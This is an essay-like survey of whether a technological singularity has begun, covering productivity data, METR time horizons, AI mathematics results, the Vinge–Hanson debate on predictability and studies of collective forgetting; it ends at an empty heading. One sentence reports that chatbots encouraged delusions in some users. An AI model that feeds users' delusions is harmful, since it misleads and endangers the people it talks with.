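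The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates Nordhaus's tests every month. It keeps three of his indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could fall in an economy where machines build machines, if each machine produces more. Nordhaus had counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity.

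On 1 July 2026, the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of its twelve indicators, six were neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, gave strong evidence.

The lab compares each indicator with what would be normal if it had stayed at its 2010 level, so an old upward trend can be rated "strong" merely by continuing. Both strong indicators continue such trends, so they fit Kurzweil's picture of steady accumulation better than a break with the past.

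American productivity may be starting to grow faster. According to KfW Research (2026), it grew by about 2.3% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.4% before generative AI. Whether AI caused the increase is unclear, and an ordinary business cycle could produce one of this size.

### Jumps in past technologies

Averages for a whole economy could hide sudden leaps in single technologies. The research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps and measured each one by how many years it put a technology ahead of its earlier trend. Suppose the record speed for some vehicle has been rising by 1 km/h a year, and the next year a new design beats the record by 150 km/h. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 150 years, so the new record came 149 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

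AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump that put them ten or more years ahead of trend, and fifteen had a jump of a century or more, but many of these jumps stood out only against patchy records. Shortly before, Grace (2020) counted 37 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead, and five others that clearly put one ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear to be sure.

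Ten jumps is a lot, but the count doesn't show how often technologies jump. AI Impacts searched for cases that seemed abrupt, and it warns that this probably skewed the sample heavily towards large jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). The survey does show that technologies sometimes jump a century ahead of their trend, which some gradualists might have doubted.

The telegraph is the clearest example. AI Impacts found that the first transatlantic cable, in 1858, cut the time needed to send a short message across the Atlantic by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The second cable, in 1866, brought another jump of 1,335 years. Steamships had by then cut the crossing to about ten days, but the cable sent electrical signals instead, and it worked only once it reached the far shore. Nuclear weapons similarly drew on a different source of energy from chemical explosives, and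 a bomb with too little uranium does not explode. A new principle that works only above some threshold is a natural source of jumps.

The first cable also failed after about three weeks, and businesses had to wait eight years for a reliable one. A sudden technical advance can come well before any sudden change in how people live.

Measuring a jump by the years of progress it equals at the previous rate makes the same improvement count for less in faster-moving fields. A sudden tenfold improvement equals about 460 years of progress for a technology that improves by 0.5% a year, less than seven for one that doubles every two years, and one for a technology that improves tenfold every year. The telegraph's figure is so large partly because the speed of ships had improved so slowly. AI could transform the world without a large jump by this measure, because its ordinary trend is so steep.

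### Whether the trends in AI have bent

METR, the non-profit that studied the pace of research at Anthropic, also tracks the length of tasks that AI can handle. It times human experts on a set of programming and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, puts the doubling time over the whole record at about 196 days. The more recent part of the record is steeper:

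| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, whole record | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023, old set of tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023, new set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | 110 days | 10-fold |

The last row comes from the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, whose author thinks the pace rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. The slope has very likely changed, but by how much is uncertain. The second and third rows cover the same period, and most of the difference between them comes from a change in the tasks, which alone cut the doubling time by a fifth.

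Individual measurements show the same pattern. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (METR first published 14.5 hours and corrected the figure in March). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. That is close to the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure, so they cannot show whether the trend has changed again since.

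If horizons began growing tenfold a year instead of threefold and kept that pace for two years, they would become 100 times as long rather than 9 times. That growth would have taken a little over four years on the old trend, so AI would be about two years ahead of it. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump. A ten-year jump on the old trend would require horizons to grow 59,000-fold at once, from an hour to about thirty years of full-time work.

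Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, began rising faster at about the same time. Late in 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Of the companies' own indices, Anthropic's shows a recent acceleration, but Google DeepMind's has risen steadily.

The most likely cause of the 2024 bend is that developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. The forum post's author expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the rest. In Kurzweil's terms, reinforcement learning would then be one more S-curve in the series. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest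 that a second cause, AI's own contribution to research, may be taking over just as the effect of the first fades.

### Two leaps in mathematics

AI progress in mathematics looks far more abrupt. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

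A score limited to between 0% and 100% will rise suddenly even when ability improves smoothly. The odds of solving a problem are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a score to go from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, the odds have to double about every 44 days. If they do so at a steady pace, the score rises from 5% to 22% in the first three and a half months, then to 59%, 89% and 98% at equal intervals. Most of the increase happens in the middle, even though the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

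The real scores were nearly as gradual. Epoch AI recorded 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, which means the odds of a correct answer had doubled about every 60 days until then. They doubled about every 37 days afterwards. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revised the problems. The trend was steep and became steeper, but the test covers only a narrow range of difficulty. A test with much harder problems would have shown 0% in both years.

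The other case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite, when the flow starts out smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

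A proof either exists or it doesn't, so a single solved problem has no trend to depart from. Like the telegraph cable, a proof is worth nothing until it is complete, so even smooth progress in ability would produce a sudden result. The 88 hours are also less startling given that ten thousand agents were working. Together they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person, though many of them must have repeated each other's work.

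Other mathematicians were also making progress on the problem. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with extensive help from AI, that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. The problem was probably within reach of existing methods, since two groups got so far within three months.

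The suddenness is still important, even though it can be explained. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations, and compressing centuries of labour into 88 hours changes how research happens, whatever the underlying trend. Of the three senses of a discontinuity, this best fits change too fast for people to follow, because experts will spend far longer than that understanding the proof.

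### Claims that it has begun

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that the singularity had started. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in January, "We have entered the Singularity." By August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it had arrived, according to *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026).

A year earlier, Altman had explained what he meant by the word. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." It describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is Kurzweil's version of the singularity with an earlier date, and it involves no jump or departure from trend, so it doesn't depend on the bends in METR's and Epoch AI's records. That also makes it hard to refute, because people could have said the same thing at any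 point on an exponential curve.

Van Rooyen put the question to two South African experts, who agreed on how to test the claim but reached opposite conclusions. The answer is clearer under stricter definitions. World output is growing at about 3% a year, far below the 20% threshold in Nordhaus's definition. The superhuman mind that Vinge's definition requires does not exist yet either, although AI is closing the gap fast in mathematics.

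## Can people foresee a world run by smarter minds?

Since no superhuman mind exists yet, nobody can check a forecast of what one would do. Arguments about Vinge's claim of unpredictability therefore must rely on comparisons and general principles. But people have been forecasting progress toward such minds for decades, and many of those forecasts can now be checked because their dates have arrived.

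### Goldfish, flatworms and the posthuman

In a 1997 interview that More quotes, Vinge imagined bringing Mark Twain to the present by time machine. Twain could understand it after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected the singularity, unlike even fast ordinary progress, to leave people in the goldfish's position. In his 2007 talk, he called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" and said this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

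These comparisons imply much more than surprise, since Twain would be surprised too. The goldfish is incapable of having the thought, so more time and better teachers would not help it.

The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon reaches a similar conclusion without an analogy to animals. *Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future* (Simon 2022) considers futures whose main actors are free of human biological and cognitive limits. Simon argues that people have to use human ideas to describe what such beings will want, so the future they describe is still a human one. If the beings are truly other than human, he argues, people cannot fathom them. His main target is Kurzweil, who wrote that intelligence will spread through the cosmos and "create the Universe it wants". Simon replies that Kurzweil cannot know this. He does think people can understand how the transition might happen,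 and that imagining posthumans helps them examine their own motives.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Astronomers describe a comet's path in human mathematics, but that does not make the path human. A chess program plays better than any human, yet anyone who knows the rules knows what counts as success for it. Simon shows that people could not know the motives of a mind unlike theirs in every respect, but he does not show that greater intelligence would make a mind that different.

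The philosopher David Roden defends a more moderate position in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011). He allows that people could understand posthumans in principle, because technology can extend human thinking. But he doubts that anyone can do so in advance, because the only adequate method would be a simulation so powerful that it might itself set off a singularity. He concludes that people who want to evaluate posthuman life should help to create it or become posthuman themselves. He adds that precaution gives them no reason to hold back, because precaution requires knowing the worst case. This argument about precaution is a bad one, because human extinction is bad enough to justify caution, and people can recognise that without knowing anything about how posthumans think.

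### The replies of 1998

Several contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion attacked the claim that people cannot foresee a world run by smarter minds. Bostrom, who had separated it from Vinge's other claims, thought it created a "mental block" and left people with no reason to try to influence the outcome. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour.

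Bostrom's main argument was about values. People will build the first superintelligences, or become them, so people can influence what those minds value. A being with very advanced technology can make the world fit its values. So a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives, and work out what kind of world each would lead to. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events start down one track they continue to its end.

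Bostrom acknowledged that someone who knew the future would contain as much pleasure as possible might still have no idea what physical arrangement would produce it, or what living in it would feel like. The forecast also fails if the builders make a serious mistake, which Bostrom did not expect the superintelligence to correct. He considered a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because nobody would choose to build it. By his argument, people can predict the result only as well as they can control which values they put in.

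Hanson objected to comparing people faced with smarter minds to goldfish faced with people, because the comparison assumes a ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand those far above it. He thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas in a general language and minds that cannot. A goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot understand anything abstract, but people already can. New kinds of mind might require new concepts, but he saw no reason why nobody could explain them. For example, researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Hanson thought the view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities", as it usually does, rather than ending at a wall, as Vinge believed.

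This is a strong reply to the claim that people could never understand, but a weaker one to the claim that they won't understand in time. Suppose someone follows one step of an explanation per second for eight hours every day. A million steps take five weeks, and a billion take 95 years. Hanson answered that groups already manage systems too complex for any one member. That helps, but a group still has to combine what its members understand. In the LessWrong post *why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod asked whether a machine could have a thought that no human could ever understand. A commenter replied that the answer has little practical importance. That seems right, since a forecaster has limited time to understand the thought.

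The programmer Hal Finney pointed out on the mailing list that even insects predict people in a way. A butterfly instinctively treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often a good prediction. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living near people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. But the butterfly's rule works only against familiar kinds of danger, and doesn't help when a farmer ploughs up the meadow.

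Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He now thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than a person's, and that its ideas might come from an extraordinary unconscious intuition. People could presumably talk to such a mind and follow its decisions, but not trace where its ideas came from. He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and said that doing so was a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

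That mostly satisfied Hanson, who wrote on 7 September that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally. The remaining dispute was about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that the world of a billion years from now is very hard to picture. Vinge's radical step was to fit that much change into a few years.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that the singularity would always stay in the future, because people's foresight would improve as their intelligence did. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a horizon, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, and did not think "horizon" was an adequate word for it. Even if Lorrey is right, only those whose minds improve would gain the foresight, so it would not help people who have to decide beforehand.

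### What no mind can do

The physicist Michael Nielsen took prediction to mean giving different futures different probabilities. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that people could not assign any such probabilities for a world dominated by AI.

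People can at least rule out some futures. Relativity gives good reason to think that no machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

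Nielsen hoped for more such limits from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, but in 1998 nearly all of its most important questions were open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI settled one of them, known as VP versus VNP. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that they published separate AI-written proofs about four hours apart. The problem concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which is found by multiplying together one number from each row, no two from the same column, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The proofs show that for any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

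*What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses a three-by-three table with the numbers 1 to 9 in order. Multiplying three numbers, one from each row and column, gives six products, which add up to 450. A table with twenty rows and columns has more than two billion billion such products. The determinant, which subtracts half of these products instead of adding them, can be computed quickly, so it was reasonable to hope for a similar shortcut for the sum. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contained only weaker lower bounds on the work required. Such a shortcut has now been ruled out, so no mind, however clever, will ever find one.

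The limit is absolute but applies only in a narrow setting. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that an ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual digits of the numbers, which gives it more possible shortcuts. That is why P versus NP, the corresponding question for ordinary computers, remains open. Growth faster than any fixed power can also be manageable in practice. A method that took n^(log₂ n) steps for n rows would be consistent with the theorem, yet it would need about 19 trillion steps for a hundred rows, which a good graphics card could do in under a second.

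So the result supports Nielsen's principle but is of little help to forecasters. People can use physics and mathematics to identify some things that a superintelligence will never do, but can learn very little from them about what it will do among the enormous range of possibilities that remain. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about a superintelligence's social, political and economic institutions.

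The proofs are also a small test of whether people can understand smarter minds. According to 张, Tom Gur of Cambridge said the proofs went far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Software could confirm the result before any mathematician had worked through the whole argument, so people knew it was true before they understood why. This looks like Vinge's mild claim coming true. But the companies also published the arguments as ordinary mathematical papers, which experts can study, as Hanson would have expected.

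### Predicting the winner without the moves

The stronger a chess player is, the less an onlooker can predict the moves, but the more confidently the onlooker can predict the result. Yudkowsky named this kind of situation "Vingean uncertainty."

An onlooker can be nearly certain that a chess grandmaster will win while knowing almost nothing about which moves the grandmaster will play. Even an onlooker who guesses each move correctly half the time has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing forty in a row. But if the grandmaster is rated 800 Elo points above the opponent, the odds of the grandmaster winning are about a hundred to one.

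This answers the strong version of Vinge's claim, because it shows that people can know something about a mind without being able to follow its thinking. It also explains why the values Bostrom discusses matter so much, since the onlooker has to know the grandmaster's goal to predict the result. If the grandmaster is secretly trying to lose, perhaps to cheer up a child, greater skill makes the onlooker's prediction worse. The goal also has to be attainable, since even a genius can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses.

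An onlooker who knows a superintelligence's goal may still fail to predict the outcome. If two superintelligences with opposed goals were evenly matched, the onlooker could not tell which would win. The onlooker may also misunderstand what is possible. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined a medieval lord facing a technologist who makes gunpowder. The lord might know that his enemy wanted the castle and still expect its walls to hold.

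The most serious gap is that someone can predict who will win a chess game without knowing which pieces will survive. Similarly, people could correctly predict that a superintelligence will achieve its aim without knowing what matters to them, such as whether they will be alive, free or employed.

Prediction is most promising for broad outcomes. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom leaves out the details of the far future and asks about a few basic features of the human condition, such as whether humanity goes extinct and whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence. A government would most want to know about these features.

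### How forecasts of the approach have fared

Kurzweil has the longest record to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and found 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", for a score of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009, and they judged roughly half right and half wrong. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

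The graders disagreed partly because Kurzweil counted some predictions as correct even though they were running a little late. Many predictions were also vague about how widely people would use a technology. For instance, he expected that people would commonly use telephones that translate between languages by 2009. Phone translation apps existed by the time he graded himself, but hardly anyone was using them to make calls. Kurzweil also knew what he had meant, which made his predictions easier to interpret but also easier to excuse. The volunteers' score is more believable, and it is still good, because predictions that specific would mostly have failed if he had been guessing.

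Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 look better now. He foresaw that people would start to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and even lovers, but he got the date wrong. This was barely true in 2019 and is plainly true in 2026. His largest predictions are still open, and he used to be less exact about them. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, he estimated that nonbiological intelligence would become dominant in "perhaps 2040 or 2050".

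Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI. The public and the superforecasters, people with unusually good records on general questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still guessed too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

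When a trend is steep, a small error in the date of a forecast produces a large error in the score. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. If the odds of a correct answer doubled every 44 days, as they did on average on the benchmark's hardest tier, going from 32% to 94% took only about seven months. AI would then have passed 32% early in the year, less than a year before Todd expected.

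When nearly all forecasters err in the same direction, they can correct the error fairly easily by moving their dates forward, so it is not a sign that the future has become unintelligible. Good scores don't show that the future is intelligible either. A prediction is scored only if somebody could state it clearly in advance, so an event that nobody could have described never counts as a miss. The delusions that chatbots have encouraged in some users are closer to that kind of failure, since few people had thought to forecast them.

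### Signs of a closing horizon

A prediction horizon is the date beyond which forecasts of a given kind do no better than guesses. Researchers could measure it by asking forecasters similar yes-or-no questions every year, about events one, two and five years away, and scoring the answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. If half the events happen, the horizon is where the average score rises to 0.25. If that point moved from five years ahead to two, the horizon would have come closer.

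Even that would not be enough to prove Vinge right, because faster progress alone shortens how far ahead people can forecast. Suppose forecasters can see three doublings ahead in the length of tasks that AI can do. If a doubling takes 196 days, as in METR's whole record, they can see about nineteen months ahead. At the fastest of the recent estimates, 110 days, they can see eleven. Their foresight covers less calendar time but the same amount of progress. This is Hanson's fog, and Kurzweil's steady acceleration would produce it too. Vinge's claim also requires forecasters to see fewer doublings ahead than before, such as one instead of three.

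It would also help to record what share of each year's important developments had appeared on anyone's list of possibilities. A falling share would mean that people were failing to imagine outcomes, as well as failing to predict when they would happen.

The best test of understanding would come after the event, when researchers could measure how long experts take to understand a machine's discovery if the machine explains it as well as it can. If patient explanation eventually works, even if it takes months instead of days, people are in Mark Twain's position. The goldfish would be the better comparison if discoveries keep proving useful but no amount of explanation helps experts understand them.

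## Does faster change make societies forget?

The continuity objection is about how much of the past a fast-changing society keeps. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting dates in books, hashtags, citations and web pages. Most of these counts measure attention, meaning how much people currently discuss or cite something, and attention can fall without any loss of knowledge. For example, people can still play a song after it leaves the charts. A society loses knowledge only when nobody can find, understand or use it any more.

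### Dates in books

*Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2011) searched about 5.2 million books, roughly 4% of all books ever published. It used mentions of each year from 1875 to 1975, such as "1951", to measure interest in that year's events. Mentions of 1951 rose sharply in 1951, stayed high for three years, halved over the next fifteen and then declined slowly. The initial decline was faster for more recent years. Mentions of 1880 took 32 years to fall to half their peak, compared with ten years for mentions of 1973. Michel and colleagues concluded that "we are forgetting our past faster with each passing year", and the Long Now Foundation's *Presentism in Google Books* took the result as a sign of growing absorption in the present.

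That conclusion is too strong, because the peaks were also rising. Suppose that mentions of a given year in books settle at 4 per million words, after an initial burst of extra mentions that shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every decade. If the burst starts at 5, total mentions start at 9 and take 23 years to halve. If it starts at 12, they start at 16 and halve in 11 years, even though long-term memory is the same and only the size of the initial burst differs. The same problem affects the team's finding that the time it took for the fame of the best-known people to halve fell from 120 years to 71 during the nineteenth century, since their peak fame was rising too.

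The collection of books also changed. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* shows that scientific writing took up a growing share of it, so books from the 1980s contain "et al." more often than those from the 1950s. A reference to "Smith et al., 1973" counts as a mention of 1973, and scientists mostly cite recent work, so a rise in references alone would make the early peaks higher. *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* found that the lifetimes of words also shortened, but it used the same books, so it is not an independent check.

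### Shorter bursts of attention

The evidence for faster turnover is better in popular culture. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the fifty most used Twitter hashtags hour by hour in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top fifty for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and for 11.9 hours in 2016. The average peak in use stayed roughly as high, but hashtags rose to it and fell from it faster.

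Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar changes in cinema tickets over forty years, phrases in books over a hundred years, and recent Google searches and Reddit comments. In their model, topics compete for limited attention. People copy each other in taking up a topic, get bored once they have consumed enough of it, and turn to something newer. If they produce and consume material faster, every stage takes less time.

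The pace of attention hardly changed in two of their datasets, citations of physics papers and visits to Wikipedia articles. The researchers suggest that people use such sources for knowledge, so popularity matters less there. The Wikipedia record covers only six years, but the physics record covers about three decades and is good evidence that public attention can speed up while experts keep using their sources much as before.

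### What remains when the talk stops

In 2019 Cristian Candia and four colleagues proposed that societies forget in two stages. At first, people remember a new song or scientific paper because others are talking about it, which is called communicative memory. Later they find it mainly through records, which is cultural memory. Let u be the attention that comes from talk and v the attention that comes from records. Then

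du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Here p is the rate at which works are forgotten straight from conversation, r the rate at which they pass into records that people keep consulting, and q the rate at which those records fall out of use. The resulting curve drops steeply and then flattens. It fitted data on citations of papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, films and athletes. Talk lasted longest for athletes, at 20 to 30 years, and only about 5.6 years for songs. For songs, films and athletes, however, the researchers compared old and new examples at a single date, so differences between generations could be mistaken for forgetting.

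Other researchers have found the same two stages on shorter timescales. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) covers 2,362 people who had died. The burst of interest after a death fell below the person's lasting level of mentions within 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) proposes a two-phase model for daily visits to Wikipedia pages about major events. These results support the shape of the curve but do not show whether forgetting has become faster.

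Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, tested that directly with American patents granted between 1976 and 1995 and physics papers published between 1950 and 1999. Their overall forgetting rate is 1 divided by the average time that a work stays in memory, which is

1/(p + r) + [r/(p + r)] × 1/q

If p is 0.4 a year, r is 0.1 and q is 0.05, people talk about a work for two years on average. One work in five then passes into the records, where it lasts another twenty years, so the overall average is six years. If p and r both double, people talk about a work for only one year, but one work in five still reaches the records and lasts twenty years there. The average falls to five years and the forgetting rate rises by a fifth, only because people talk about each work for less time.

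Candia and Uzzi found that all three rates had risen, so the records were falling out of use faster too. Forgetting also rose with the number of papers or patents, but much of that link disappeared once they allowed for changes that affected every field in the same year. The estimated effect fell from 0.75 to 0.17 for physics and from 1.22 to 0.74 for patents. The decay is also relative, so an old paper's share of attention can shrink because more papers compete with it, even if as many people read it as before.

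Highly cited work fared better, because more of it passed into the lasting records. Candia and Uzzi think that physicists and inventors respond to the growing volume of new work by selecting what is worth keeping. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the researchers identified highly cited works by their citations several years after publication, which excluded works that people had already forgotten by then.

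### Fields too large to follow

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that readers with too many new papers to judge fall back on the famous ones, and that new ideas arriving all at once prevent each other from spreading. They compare this to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interfere with each other.

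Their statistical estimates for small and large fields differ sharply:

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Less than a year |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |

In the largest research fields, a paper that doesn't become famous almost at once has little chance of ever doing so. The most-cited papers in these fields receive at least as many citations each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer. After ten years at that rate, they would receive less than a sixth as many citations a year as they did at first.

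Fields tend to grow as they age, and an old field may have a settled canon simply because researchers found the right ideas. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they accounted for time, but they could not rule out other causes. Physics Today's *It's all too much* raises the possibility that averaging over a field as broad as applied physics could produce false correlations. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the measure of disruption is also flawed. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the paper it cites, which lowers the score even if science has not changed.

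The citation studies make sense together if large fields remember their classics very well and almost everything else badly. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues saw little change in physics, perhaps partly because they looked only at the top papers. Chu and Evans describe fields so attached to old work that they cannot take in new work, which is closer to the opposite of Santayana's fear that people who retain nothing would remain infants.

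### Vanishing pages

Web pages are a more literal case of loss. *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center report (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), found that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Of the pages sampled from the whole decade, a quarter were no longer accessible. In most cases the site still worked and only the page had gone (quoted in Price, *New Report From Pew Research*, 2024). According to ISSN's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), 54% of Wikipedia pages had at least one dead link among their references.

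Many of these pages survive elsewhere. In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Internet Archive checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, its collection of saved pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, but 16% had copies in the collection, leaving 10% without one. Among the general pages from 2013, counting saved copies lowers the loss from 38% to about 23%. If pages disappear at a steady rate, half would be lost in about 26 years instead of about 14.

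The true loss could be higher or lower, because Internet Archive did not check whether pages that loaded still held their original content, or look in smaller archives. A further 18% of the addresses worked but had no saved copy, so they could still vanish. Archives can also fail. Bingham (2026) wrote in *The UK Web Archive* in January that the archive's website was still offline more than two years after a cyber-attack on the British Library.

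These figures do not show that faster change causes more loss. Pew had no earlier period for comparison, and a deleted page may have held only outdated information, such as last year's opening hours. New ways of recording can also alter what a society remembers. In *Human Collective Memory from Biographical Data*, Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2016) found that the number of memorable people per capita changed sharply when printing arrived, and again when newspapers and journals matured.

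### Lost skills and quiet revolutions

Useful techniques seem to survive better than web pages. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg observed that societies had rarely lost a technology for good. Some methods, such as the Roman recipe for concrete, vanished when a civilisation collapsed, but Greek engineers could do roughly what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier, and more. His observation is plausible, but it is an impression rather than a count, and it would miss techniques that left no trace.

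The anthropologist Joseph Henrich studied the best-known exception in 2004. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians no longer made bone tools, which their ancestors had used for thousands of years, and they did not fish with hooks or nets. Henrich's explanation is that people learn a difficult skill by copying the best practitioner they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population has a better chance of producing one of those. If z is the average skill and N the number of learners, the change in each generation is

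Δz = −α + β(0.58 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.58). That takes about 600 people for a fairly simple skill, with α/β at 7, and about 4,500 for a harder one, with α/β at 9. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, so its people could have kept the simpler skill and slowly lost the harder one.

Other archaeologists dispute this account, and some think Tasmanians gave up fishing because other food yielded more for the same effort. But in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of two to sixteen people to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups preserved the skills better.

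Tasmanians lost skills through thousands of years of isolation, not through rapid change, but rapid change could have a similar effect by spreading people across more specialities. If 40,000 researchers are divided evenly among ten specialities, each has 4,000 people. If the same researchers are divided among a hundred, each has 400, too few to sustain even the simpler skill in the example. Written records reduce the danger by making copying more accurate, but they help less with skills that people learn mainly by working beside an expert.

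People have also absorbed some large changes without obvious trouble. In *Why the Singularity won’t be as big a deal*, an extract from a 2012 book, Arbesman recounts work by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on two episodes of exponential growth: the expansion of Portugal's empire in the fifteenth century and the improvement of clocks over about a thousand years. Clocks eventually measured time more finely than people can perceive it. Magee and Devezas noted that there is no record of "clock riots", even though a given community often went through the change in less than a generation.

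The absence of riots is a low standard, and two examples chosen by the researchers cannot show how people usually cope. Portugal may have adapted well to having an empire, but many of the people it conquered or enslaved lost their homes, languages and traditions, so the continuity objection describes their experience fairly well.

### What AI does to memory

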